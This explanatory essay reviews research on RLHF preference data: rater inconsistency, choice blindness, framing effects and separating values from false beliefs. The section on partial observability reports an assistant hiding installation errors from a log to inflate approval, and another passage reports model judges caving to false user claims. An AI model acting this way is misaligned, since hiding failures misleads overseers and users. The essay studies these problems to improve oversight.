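Psychologists have found similar effects in simple choices. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose one option over another but give the rejected option a higher number when rating both, an effect called preference reversal. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently between two plans for fighting a disease when the results are described as lives saved rather than as deaths, although the outcomes are the same.

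Ratings and choices can also conflict when people judge chatbot answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found inconsistencies between the two methods on 500 pairs of responses. For example, people treated 31% of the pairs as equal when they ranked the responses and 41% when they rated them.

Some answers depend more on how a question is presented than on what it is about. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites surveys in which people answered differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising than when asked whether it should "allow" it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned its position as a reason.

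Developers can use wording to steer raters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the question it asked people about an agent's behaviour. One version encouraged them to judge the behaviour by the reward it collected, and another by how far it fell short of the best possible behaviour. When the learning method assumed the standard that the question encouraged, the learned reward functions led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from answers to a neutral question.

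### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgements in two existing data sets. One was PRISM, whose participants rated answers to prompts they had written. The other was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts ranged from benign to clearly harmful, with many borderline cases.

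Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms and 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent. However, in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. The PRISM figures also include ratings of different answers to the same prompt. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs in the first result involved identical answers, so in the others the rater may have had good reason to give different scores.

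The researchers then examined 44 cases in which someone had given inconsistent scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One person gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and one as a real but unsettled view. The remaining four were artefacts, such as a middling score for a reply that only repeated the prompt.

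We can't use these numbers to estimate how common each kind of label is, because the researchers examined only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depended on their judgement of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. For example, they judged that nobody could have a preference about a routine greeting, so they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce identical scores.

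PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, but it contains three pairs of prompts that, in one researcher's judgement, make the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores for such a pair were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other prompt in the pair.

Without repeats of the same wording, it is unclear how much of this variation the wording caused. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so the change of wording, or some real difference between the requests, shifted many raters' scores in the same direction. Two questions about reverse-engineering software averaged 48 and 49, although 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Those differences went in both directions, so they could come from uncertain or careless scoring rather than the wording.

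### What removing inconsistent raters changes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100, but their detailed results imply smaller effects.

The 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. To obtain the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and classified a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and draws from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The reported 18.7% is probably the sum of these, 28 of the 150 prompts, but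 removing the less consistent raters reverses only the 17, or about 11%.

Removing raters at random would also reverse some verdicts, because many prompts are borderline. If 52 of 100 raters score a prompt above 50, a randomly chosen half would reach the opposite verdict about a quarter of the time. The researchers compared each half with the full pool, not random halves. But the gap in average ratings is too large to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

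Their measure of inconsistency can also make a clear standard look like a weak or absent preference. For each rater and topic, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variance of the rater's scores by the variance expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores. They take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But the prompts within a topic differ in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater gives every privacy prompt 30 and every self-harm prompt 90, while another gives mild prompts 10 and severe ones 90 on both topics. The first rater's ratio is 0. If each topic has as many mild prompts as severe ones, the second rater's ratio is about 1, even though this rater applies a clear standard and pays closer attention to what each prompt asks.

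Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove people who judge case by case. In PluriHarms, raters with higher ratios tended to be more lenient, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm rating. Part of this correlation may come from the scale, since someone who scores most harmful prompts near 100 has little room to vary within a harmful topic. Removing raters with high ratios would still give lenient opinions less weight. It would probably not change the demographic mix much, because age, education, politics and other recorded traits hardly predicted the ratio.

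Inconsistency can also be a sign of a weak preference. If a rater chooses A over B 75% of the time, the rater favours A, and the Bradley–Terry model represents this as a score gap of 1.1. Bradley–Terry is a random utility model, so it treats each choice as a stable score plus noise. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to interpret constructed preferences, and that training on them can be defensible, but they argue that such models don't distinguish weak preferences from two other sources of inconsistency. The rater may have a non-attitude, meaning no preference at all, or the choices may vary with wording or presentation order, and a reward model should not learn those effects.

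The second part of this reply is more persuasive when raters choose between two responses. If 30% of raters guess at random and the rest choose A 80% of the time, A's share falls to 71%, but A still wins. However, variation caused by wording or order can change the winner, and collecting more labels in the same way would not correct it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces better reward models.

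### Choice blindness

Wu tested whether raters notice when someone else changes their answer. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, shown side by side. After half of the choices, participants saw a single response on a new page, presented as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why they chose it. In four of the 20 trials, this was actually the response they had rejected. The response had no A or B label, and participants could not look back at the pair.

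Participants pointed out 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never pointed out any. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In earlier experiments, people noticed 13% of swaps of face photographs and a third to a half of reversals of their moral and political views.

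The experiment shows that a rater's explanation is a poor check on a label, which is a problem for methods that train reward models on written reasons. It does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because participants made their choices before the swap. Someone can choose a response for good reasons and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts it was, or trust the page more than their own memory. Some explanations drew on the response the participant had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Asking participants to choose again would have tested more directly whether their preferences were stable.

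Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. After a model had chosen a response, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models could still see their earlier replies. When those replies contained a choice without reasoning, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 52%. Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the user correctly stated the model's choice but said the other response was much better, the median model switched 91% of the time. The models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are older than the leading models of late 2026, so current rates may differ.

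In a third experiment, Wu reversed some of the HH-RLHF labels at random and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank faster. For the smaller model, the gap halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, compared with about 33% for the larger model.

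As more labels are reversed, the score gap shrinks before accuracy falls, because the preferred response still wins most comparisons. If 80% of people prefer a response and 10% of labels are reversed, it wins 74% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05. With 30% reversed, it wins 62% and the gap is 0.49, but it still ranks first. The labels stop containing information about which response people prefer only when 50% are reversed. At that level, Wu found that using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses was no better than picking at random. Nobody knows what share of real labels is reversed in this way, and the choice-blindness experiment did not measure it.

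### When raters' judgements shift together

Random reversals shrink the score gaps without favouring any particular kind of response. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions, such as repeated exposure to distressing material, may change a rater's emotional state and attention, and therefore which responses the rater prefers. Unlike random reversals, this could shift many labels in the same direction if many raters work under the same conditions.

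Let p₀ be the share of raters who would choose a response in their ordinary state, f the share of judgements made in the altered state, and δ the change that this state makes to the choice rate. The recorded rate is then

p̄ = p₀ + fδ.

If the altered state affects 20% of judgements and raises the chance of choosing a response by 15 percentage points in those judgements, a response that would have received 50% of the choices receives 53%. Collecting more labels brings the estimate closer to 53%, not 50%. If every judgement were affected, the estimate would approach 65%. Averaging removes an influence only if its effects on different raters cancel out.

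If raters choose a response 53% of the time instead of 50%, the gap between the two responses' Bradley–Terry scores grows by 0.12. With a weak drift penalty of β = 0.1, training would then multiply the model's odds of giving the favoured response by 3.3. Quality checks based on agreement would not catch this shift, because raters who shift together still agree.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no data that confirm it. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, and there is little about people who compare chatbot answers. They make five predictions:

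- Raters will increasingly favour unconditional emotional validation as their exposure to distressing content accumulates.
- In the trained models, immediate and strong validation will appear mainly in replies to distressed or lonely users, not in replies to neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions will differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models will offer more validation relative to practical advice or outside resources.
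- Affected models will give fewer formulaic refusals when a prompt is on the border between a safety risk and a request for support.

Only the first prediction concerns the raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others could come true even if the raters' state had no effect, for example if a company deliberately designed its model to be warm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study comparing public models from successive stages of training. It would test whether their measures of emotional style work, but not whether the raters' state caused any differences between the models.

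### Four checks, in order

A developer can start by showing raters some of the same pairs again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, in a different session or with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater to assess individual consistency, but that is too few to judge most individuals. Someone who guesses every time would match 14 or more of 20 earlier choices about 6% of the time. The results are more useful when combined across raters to find types of prompt that many of them label inconsistently.

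Asking a rater to judge the same pair again can show that their answers are unstable but not why, since guessing and constructing a preference on the spot can produce similar inconsistencies. Repetition would also miss a rater who always picks the response on the left, because their answers never change if the layout stays the same. It could detect a change in a rater's state only if the rater judged the pair both before and after the change.

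The next check is to reword the question or the prompt and compare the results with those from exact repeats. If 32% of raters change their choice when the wording stays the same and 40% do when it changes, only the extra 8 points are evidence of sensitivity to wording. The new version must also ask the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a substitute for "Is this response helpful?", but they reject adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy. Rewording can expose preferences that depend on how a question is framed, but it cannot show which version better reflects what the rater values. It also misses raters who follow the same habit however the question is worded.

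Swapping the positions of the two responses tests whether a rater chooses by position. A rater who always picks the left-hand response will reverse every choice, while one who guesses will reverse about half. Randomising the order for each rater does not replace this check, because opposite habits can cancel out in the average. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second of two randomly ordered responses almost exactly half the time, whereas three language models favoured it, one of them more than 60% of the time. Some of the people could still have favoured the first response and others the second. Swapping cannot reveal a habit of choosing the longer response.

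The last check is whether different groups understand the question in the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can pass the first three checks by applying the same meaning every time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of responses were. Their ratings were stable when they saw a pair again after a delay and in reverse order, but agreement between raters about similarity of meaning was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such differences can also arise in PRISM, because Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good.

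Researchers can look for different readings of a question by comparing people from two groups who answer most other questions alike and seeing whether they still diverge on that one. Psychometricians call this a test for differential item functioning. For example, two groups may agree on which of two replies to a bereaved user is more informative and which is kinder, but disagree on which is more "helpful". They could disagree about the word or about what a bereaved person needs. Asking which reply they would rather receive can help distinguish the two. If the groups agree on that, they probably read "helpful" differently, and the developer should define it more clearly. If they disagree, at least part of the difference is probably in what they want. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria.

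A rater can pass all four checks and still be mistaken, for instance by consistently preferring a confident answer that happens to be false.

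## Separating what raters value from what they believe and get wrong

Suppose a developer has solved every problem described so far. Raters judge randomly assigned pairs, their choice rates stay the same across days and layouts, and the reward model includes every feature that affects their choices. The developer then knows what people choose, but learning what they value also requires knowing how their values lead to their choices. Someone who picks a confident answer may like confidence, or may wrongly expect the confident answer to be correct.

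### Many values fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function R states how much a person values each action in each situation. A planner p turns those values into actions, and includes the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

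p(R) = π.

An observer who wants to learn a person's reward function R sees only the person's policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner (a map from reward functions to policies) that produces π from that reward function. This is because a planner can ignore its input and always return π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function as a description of a person's values.

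When several theories fit the facts equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks whatever has the highest immediate reward.
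- The person values everything except what they do, and the planner picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward.

Each needs only a few lines of code beyond a description of π. No explanation can be much shorter, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce π. A realistic one needs more, since it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. For example, researchers found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include that difference.

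Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are longer. Their results also require a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is a single symbol. But one of their results doesn't depend on realistic explanations being long. For any planner and reward function, we can reverse the sign of the rewards and add an instruction to the planner to reverse them back. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

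### Reversing a reward model

The same reversal works on preference data. Let k be a rater's sensitivity, which determines how strongly a difference in scores affects the choice:

P(y chosen over y′) = σ(k [r(y) − r(y′)]).

If r(y) = 2, r(y′) = 1 and k = 1, the rater chooses y 73% of the time. A second rater with scores of −2 and −1 and k = −1 also chooses y 73% of the time, because the two minus signs cancel. This rater values y less than y′ and tends to choose what they value less. Reversing the signs of k and all the scores leaves every choice probability in the data set unchanged, however many comparisons it contains.

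Developers rarely notice this because they set k to 1, which also fixes the scale of the scores. Making k positive assumes that raters tend to choose what they value, and no comparison can test that assumption. If the sign of k could differ across ten topics, because raters might follow their values when judging recipes but choose against them when judging medicines, 1,024 different sets of values would fit the same choices.

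### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term normative assumption for a claim about someone's values or planner that observation cannot establish, such as setting k above zero. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives more everyday examples, such as the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Other assumptions concern which of a person's own preferences should take priority, for instance that moral values matter more than tastes. Gorman and Armstrong compare these assumptions to the labelled examples that some machine-learning methods need before they can use unlabelled data.

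Nobody seriously believes that raters choose what they like least, and a modest assumption about human competence solves part of the problem. If raters choose the response they value more over half the time on every pair, the majority's choice is always the better one by their own standards. A few pairs with an obvious answer, such as a useful reply and a page of gibberish, would settle the overall sign of the inferred values. Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful that minimal assumptions, combined with enough data, could identify the rest. They point out that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, which they could not do without already sharing such assumptions.

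However, competence on every pair is a much stronger assumption than competence on most pairs. If the majority is right about 900 of 1,000 pairs, the choices do not show which 100 it got wrong. Those 100 errors matter disproportionately because training selects for responses with high scores, which will include the ones that raters overrate.

Gorman and Armstrong simulated this problem with a system that recommends videos. Each video had five features related to what users enjoy and five related to tricks that keep them watching, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user watched to the end was

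e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video and the user's weaknesses. The formula treats the two distances identically, so viewing records alone could not show which five features the user valued. A system that knew everything about its users and picked the video they were most likely to finish succeeded about 77% of the time. But the average value to the user was −2.4, on a scale where 0 means doing something else. Picking the video that users would most enjoy gave a value of about +3, although they finished only 46% of those videos.

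Gorman and Armstrong built the harmful tricks into their model, so the simulation can't show how common the problem is. It does show why the modest assumption fails when mistakes are all biased in the same direction, as happens when many raters share false beliefs.

### A false belief that looks like a taste

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't hold the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. Her values are opposite in the two cases, but she takes the same action because her beliefs also differ.

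Now consider a rater choosing between a confident answer and a hedged one. The rater values only correctness, and believes that confident answers are right 80% of the time and hedged ones 60%. In fact the reverse holds. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the rater's sensitivity is 5, the log-odds of choosing the confident answer are

5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 1,

which gives a choice rate of 73%. A different rater knows the true rates but likes a confident tone, and values it at 0.4. For this rater the log-odds are

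5 × (0.6 − 0.8 + 0.4) = 1,

so the choice rate is also 73%. The two raters would produce the same labels however many such pairs they judged.

A reward model trained on either rater's labels would favour confidence. That suits the informed rater, who values a confident answer at 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 on average and a hedged one at 0.8. The misinformed rater would get correct answers 60% of the time, when hedged answers would have been correct 80% of the time. Any combination of believed difference in accuracy and taste for confidence that adds up to 0.2 would fit the labels equally well.

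### Showing some raters a fact-check

Giving some raters more information can separate the two explanations. Suppose the developer has experts check both answers in every pair and shows the results to a randomly chosen half of the raters. The table gives the share of choices that favour the confident answer.

| | Misinformed, values only correctness | Informed, also likes confidence |
|---|---|---|
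| No fact-check shown | 73% | 73% |
| Both answers right, or both wrong | 50% | 88% |
| Only the hedged answer right | 1% | 5% |
| Only the confident answer right | 99% | more than 99% |

Pairs of equally accurate answers are the most informative. A rater who cares only about correctness is indifferent between them and should choose each 50% of the time, whatever the rater's sensitivity. Any preference must therefore come from something else.

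The developer should not simply average over all the pairs, because a fall in the overall rate is not always evidence of a false belief. If the two answers' errors are independent, the fact-check lowers the informed rater's overall rate too, from 73% to 63%, because it shows which answer is right in each pair and the hedged one is right more often.

Random assignment matters because raters who choose to open a fact-check probably care more about accuracy than those who don't. But it cannot guarantee that raters read or believe the fact-check. If half of the misinformed raters ignored it, 62% of this group's choices would favour the confident answer when both were right, and the group would appear to mildly prefer confidence.

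The design also assumes that the fact-check changes only raters' beliefs about correctness. Raters might infer from the fact-check that the developer wants them to reward accuracy, and those who normally enjoy a confident tone might then suppress that preference. Raters may also take confidence as a sign of something besides correctness, such as completeness. In that case the 88% could reflect another false belief, which the fact-check would not correct.

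A normative assumption is still necessary. A rater who disliked correct answers and tended to choose what they disliked would respond to the fact-check exactly as the misinformed rater does. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that we could learn whether Alice wants love or money by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people pursue what they want.

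### Beliefs about what the model can do

Raters can also be wrong about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver and worse for a clumsy one, so a rater who watches a clip of the car on that road has to guess how well it will drive afterwards.

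Their preference model makes this guess explicit:

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(k [A₁ − A₂]).

A₁ and A₂ are the total advantages of the actions in the two clips. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation, given how the rater expects the agent to behave from then on. Suppose a safe action yields 0, while a risky one leads to a choice where the agent gains 1 if it acts correctly and loses 1 otherwise. A rater who expects it to act correctly 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.8 and prefers it. If the trained agent acts correctly only 30% of the time, the risky action is actually worth −0.4.

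Dandekar and colleagues compare raters' beliefs with an ideal set of beliefs, which would lead to the best agent that training on the given pairs can produce. If a rater's estimate of one action's value is wrong by δ, they prove that the trained agent's expected return falls short of the best achievable by at most

δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight given to each successive step. With δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2. The proof assumes noiseless preferences between single steps and an agent that learns each situation separately. It also treats the ideal beliefs as the true values of the actions, since beliefs that merely put the actions in the right order would not support the bound. For several errors, Dandekar and colleagues use the largest δ in the same formula. But a rater who overrates one action by 0.2 and underrates another by 0.2 can reverse a true difference of almost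 0.4, so the safe bound is twice as large.

They then tested the idea with simulated raters and an agent crossing a small grid with cliffs. The agent moved at random a fixed share of the time, and the raters held different beliefs about that share. The table gives the trained agent's average return.

| Share of the agent's moves that are random | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters assume no random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
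| Raters know the true share | 7.92 | 1.47 | −3.70 | −7.36 |

Raters' accurate beliefs about the agent's control helped when that control was poor, because raters who assumed perfect control taught the agent to walk beside the cliffs. But when 10% of the agent's moves were random, the raters who wrongly assumed perfect control produced the better agent.

A randomised study tested whether such beliefs affect people's real choices. Before judging 15 pairs of driving clips, participants saw a video of the car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Participants who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would make more cautious choices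 than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The study is weaker evidence than its random assignment suggests. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Participants gave those answers after seeing the videos, so the filter may have kept different kinds of people in each group. People who saw the crash wrote more negative comments about the car's skills, which fits the belief explanation, but the crash may also have made safety seem more important to them in general.

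Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour before they judge. They consider this manipulation if the examples are unrepresentative. For example, a developer who showed only the system's successes could get bolder preferences from the same people.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The fact-check gave raters information they lacked about an answer they could read in full. When a language model runs commands or searches the web, raters may not see what it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand. The evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of a ball, because it looked as if the hand had grasped the ball.

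Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can hide error messages from the log. Suppose leaving the system untouched is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user doesn't know that something is broken. A rater who sees no error and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the log at −0.5. Hiding the error therefore raises the apparent value from −4 to −0.5 but lowers the true value from −4 to −5.

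Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The model makes raters overestimate it more, and earns more approval, than it would with the best possible behaviour. The opposite problem, overjustification, arises when raters are too suspicious. If they assume that a silent log means the assistant skipped the work, it learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read, serving their values less well to avoid being underestimated. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each course of events always produces the same log, a model that maximises raters' approval but does not best serve their values must show at least one of these faults, compared with a model that does best serve their values but does not maximise approval.

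Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's judgement of the log as a judgement of what happened. A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could do better, by assigning the judgement to what the rater thought had happened. But this may still not identify the rater's values. Suppose a log reports a successful installation, and the rater believes there is a 90% chance that it was clean and a 10% chance that the assistant hid errors along the way. If the rater values this log at 1 relative to doing nothing, then

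0.9 × (value of a clean success) + 0.1 × (value of a success with hidden errors) = 1.

Values of 10 and −80 satisfy the equation, but so do 1 and 1, and 0 and 10. A developer who inferred 0 and 10 would train the assistant to hide errors, even if they modeled the rater's beliefs perfectly.

Lang and colleagues give the general condition. Let B be a table of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each possible log and a column for each course of events, and let G be the true value of each course of events. The values that fit all the choices are exactly those of the form

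G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ is a change that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every log. G′ must also be a change that could come from adding up rewards for individual states. The ambiguity disappears if the only such G′ is zero.

More varied observations can separate what raters value from what they believe. In the example, a detailed log might convince the rater that an installation was clean. If the rater values that log at 10, the equation gives −80 for a success with hidden errors. The structure of the rewards can also be enough. Choices and beliefs together determine the values in Lang and colleagues' example of overly long logs, but not in their example of hidden errors.

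Raters are unlikely to form probabilities over every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features. In one of their examples, an evaluator judges blocks of code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't notice. If the evaluator notices none in the other blocks either, the scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a reward function that favours them fits the scores perfectly. Adding one block where the evaluator does notice a vulnerability resolves the problem, even though the evaluator still misses the first. Lang and Forré prove that the values are identified if the features that the evaluator believes are present, taken across all the observations, can be combined to reproduce every combination of features that can really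 occur.

All of this requires knowing what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues prove that, when no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But the inference can still magnify errors. In the installation example, a developer who assumed a 15% chance of hidden errors instead of 10% would infer a value of −50 instead of −80.

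In four tests with simulated raters, ordinary RLHF never learned the best behaviour, while a version that used the rater's true beliefs learned it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because, under their theory, the values were still ambiguous. Lang and Forré hope to relax the requirement to know the rater's exact beliefs by using a broader model, which can represent many combinations of values and beliefs, including the true one. A broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so it requires more varied observations. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large language model, but have not tested the idea.

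### Respecting choices without inferring values

Economists face the same difficulty when people's choices depend on something that shouldn't matter. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid having to separate values from planners by defining welfare in terms of choices themselves. They describe a choice situation as a set of options X and an ancillary condition d, a feature, such as the order of the options, that may affect the choice but should not affect our view of what is good for the person. Option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any condition the analyst counts as relevant.

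If a rater chooses response A over B in every layout, A is better for that rater. If the rater chooses A in one layout and B in another, the two are unranked. Bernheim and Rangel show that no rule can rank more pairs than this one without overruling a choice. They leave the remaining pairs unranked, arguing that choice patterns alone cannot show which of two conflicting choices to trust.

They assume that the person would choose something in every situation, and that the relevant situations include every finite set of options under at least one condition. P* then never forms a cycle. Preference data usually break the second assumption, because raters see only pairs. Suppose a rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A. With pairs alone, P* forms a cycle. If we also learned that the rater would pick A from all three, P* would no longer rank A and C against each other, which would remove the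 cycle.

Raters' choices are also noisy, which makes the "never" in the rule hard to satisfy. Someone who chooses A 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of choosing it in every one of 20 trials. An analyst would have to apply the rule to choice rates, for instance by testing whether A wins more than half the time in every layout, and would need many judgements from each rater.

False beliefs are a harder problem for this approach. The misinformed rater favours confident answers in every layout, so P* would rank those answers higher. The fact-check doesn't create a conflict with this ranking, because Bernheim and Rangel define the options partly by the information available to the chooser. An answer that experts have checked is a different option from the same answer unchecked. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate people, but the reason for excluding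 one has to come from outside the choices, as a normative assumption does.

### People whose choices do not depend on the frame

Applying Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires knowing what each person would choose under several conditions, but most data sets record only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what can be learned from such data. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out to refuse.

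Goldin and Reck make four assumptions about such a frame:

- The frame does not change which option a person really prefers.
- Which frame a person sees is unrelated to how that person would choose, as random assignment guarantees.
- People who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

The 40% who opt in go against the default, so they would also share their data under the other policy, and they prefer to share it. By the same reasoning, the 35% who opt out prefer not to share it. These two groups make up 75% of customers, and 53% of them (40/75) prefer sharing. The remaining 25% follow the default and could prefer either option, so the share of all customers who prefer sharing lies between 40% and 65%.

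The same arithmetic applies to raters if the confident answer wins 65% of choices when it appears on the left and 40% when it appears on the right. Position is unlikely to change what anyone prefers, and a developer can easily randomise it. The last assumption is less safe, because some raters may favour the left and others the right. Without it, the raters whose choices don't depend on position could be as few as 5% of the total, and anywhere from 5% to 100% of all raters could prefer the confident answer.

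Goldin and Reck narrow these ranges by extending the preferences of consistent choosers to everyone else, after adjusting for recorded differences between them. This assumes that, among people with the same recorded traits, consistency is unrelated to preference. In their data on workplace pensions, the employees whose choices depended more on the default were more likely to prefer joining the plan, so using only the consistent employees would have underestimated the share who prefer joining. Developers who discard inconsistent raters and treat the rest as representative risk the same error.

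Goldin and Reck's alternative is to vary something, such as time pressure, that changes how easily the frame influences people but not what they prefer. This would be difficult with raters because someone with less time to read two long answers may rely more on the answers' positions, but will also know less about their content and so may form different beliefs about which is better.

False beliefs can violate the assumption about consistent choosers. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that it fails when people make the same mistake under every frame, as the misinformed rater does by choosing the confident answer whether it is on the left or the right. Randomising the fact-check as well as the position would help. If a rater learned that both answers were correct and still chose the confident one in both positions, that would be better evidence of a taste for confidence, provided the rater had no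 other false belief about what a confident answer offers.

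## Designing a study that can answer the question

No study has the resources to apply every remedy described so far to every judgement, and few need to. A researcher can choose which remedies to use in four steps: state the estimand, draw the assumed causes as a graph, list the threats to identification, and, for each threat, choose the design feature that removes it with the fewest resources.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether a chatbot should use more lists. "Do people like lists?" is too vague to define an estimand, because the answer could depend on who is judging, what they asked and what the alternative is. A usable estimand would be the effect of presenting the chatbot's answer as a list instead of prose on the probability that adult users prefer to receive it over a second answer, averaged over last month's prompts.

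A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's graph for preference data, the prompt and each of the two responses affect the reward that the rater gives that response, and the two rewards determine the rater's choice. The rater's circumstances, such as expertise, also affect the rewards. When raters write their own prompts, there is also an arrow from their circumstances to the prompt. Assigning prompts at random removes that arrow.

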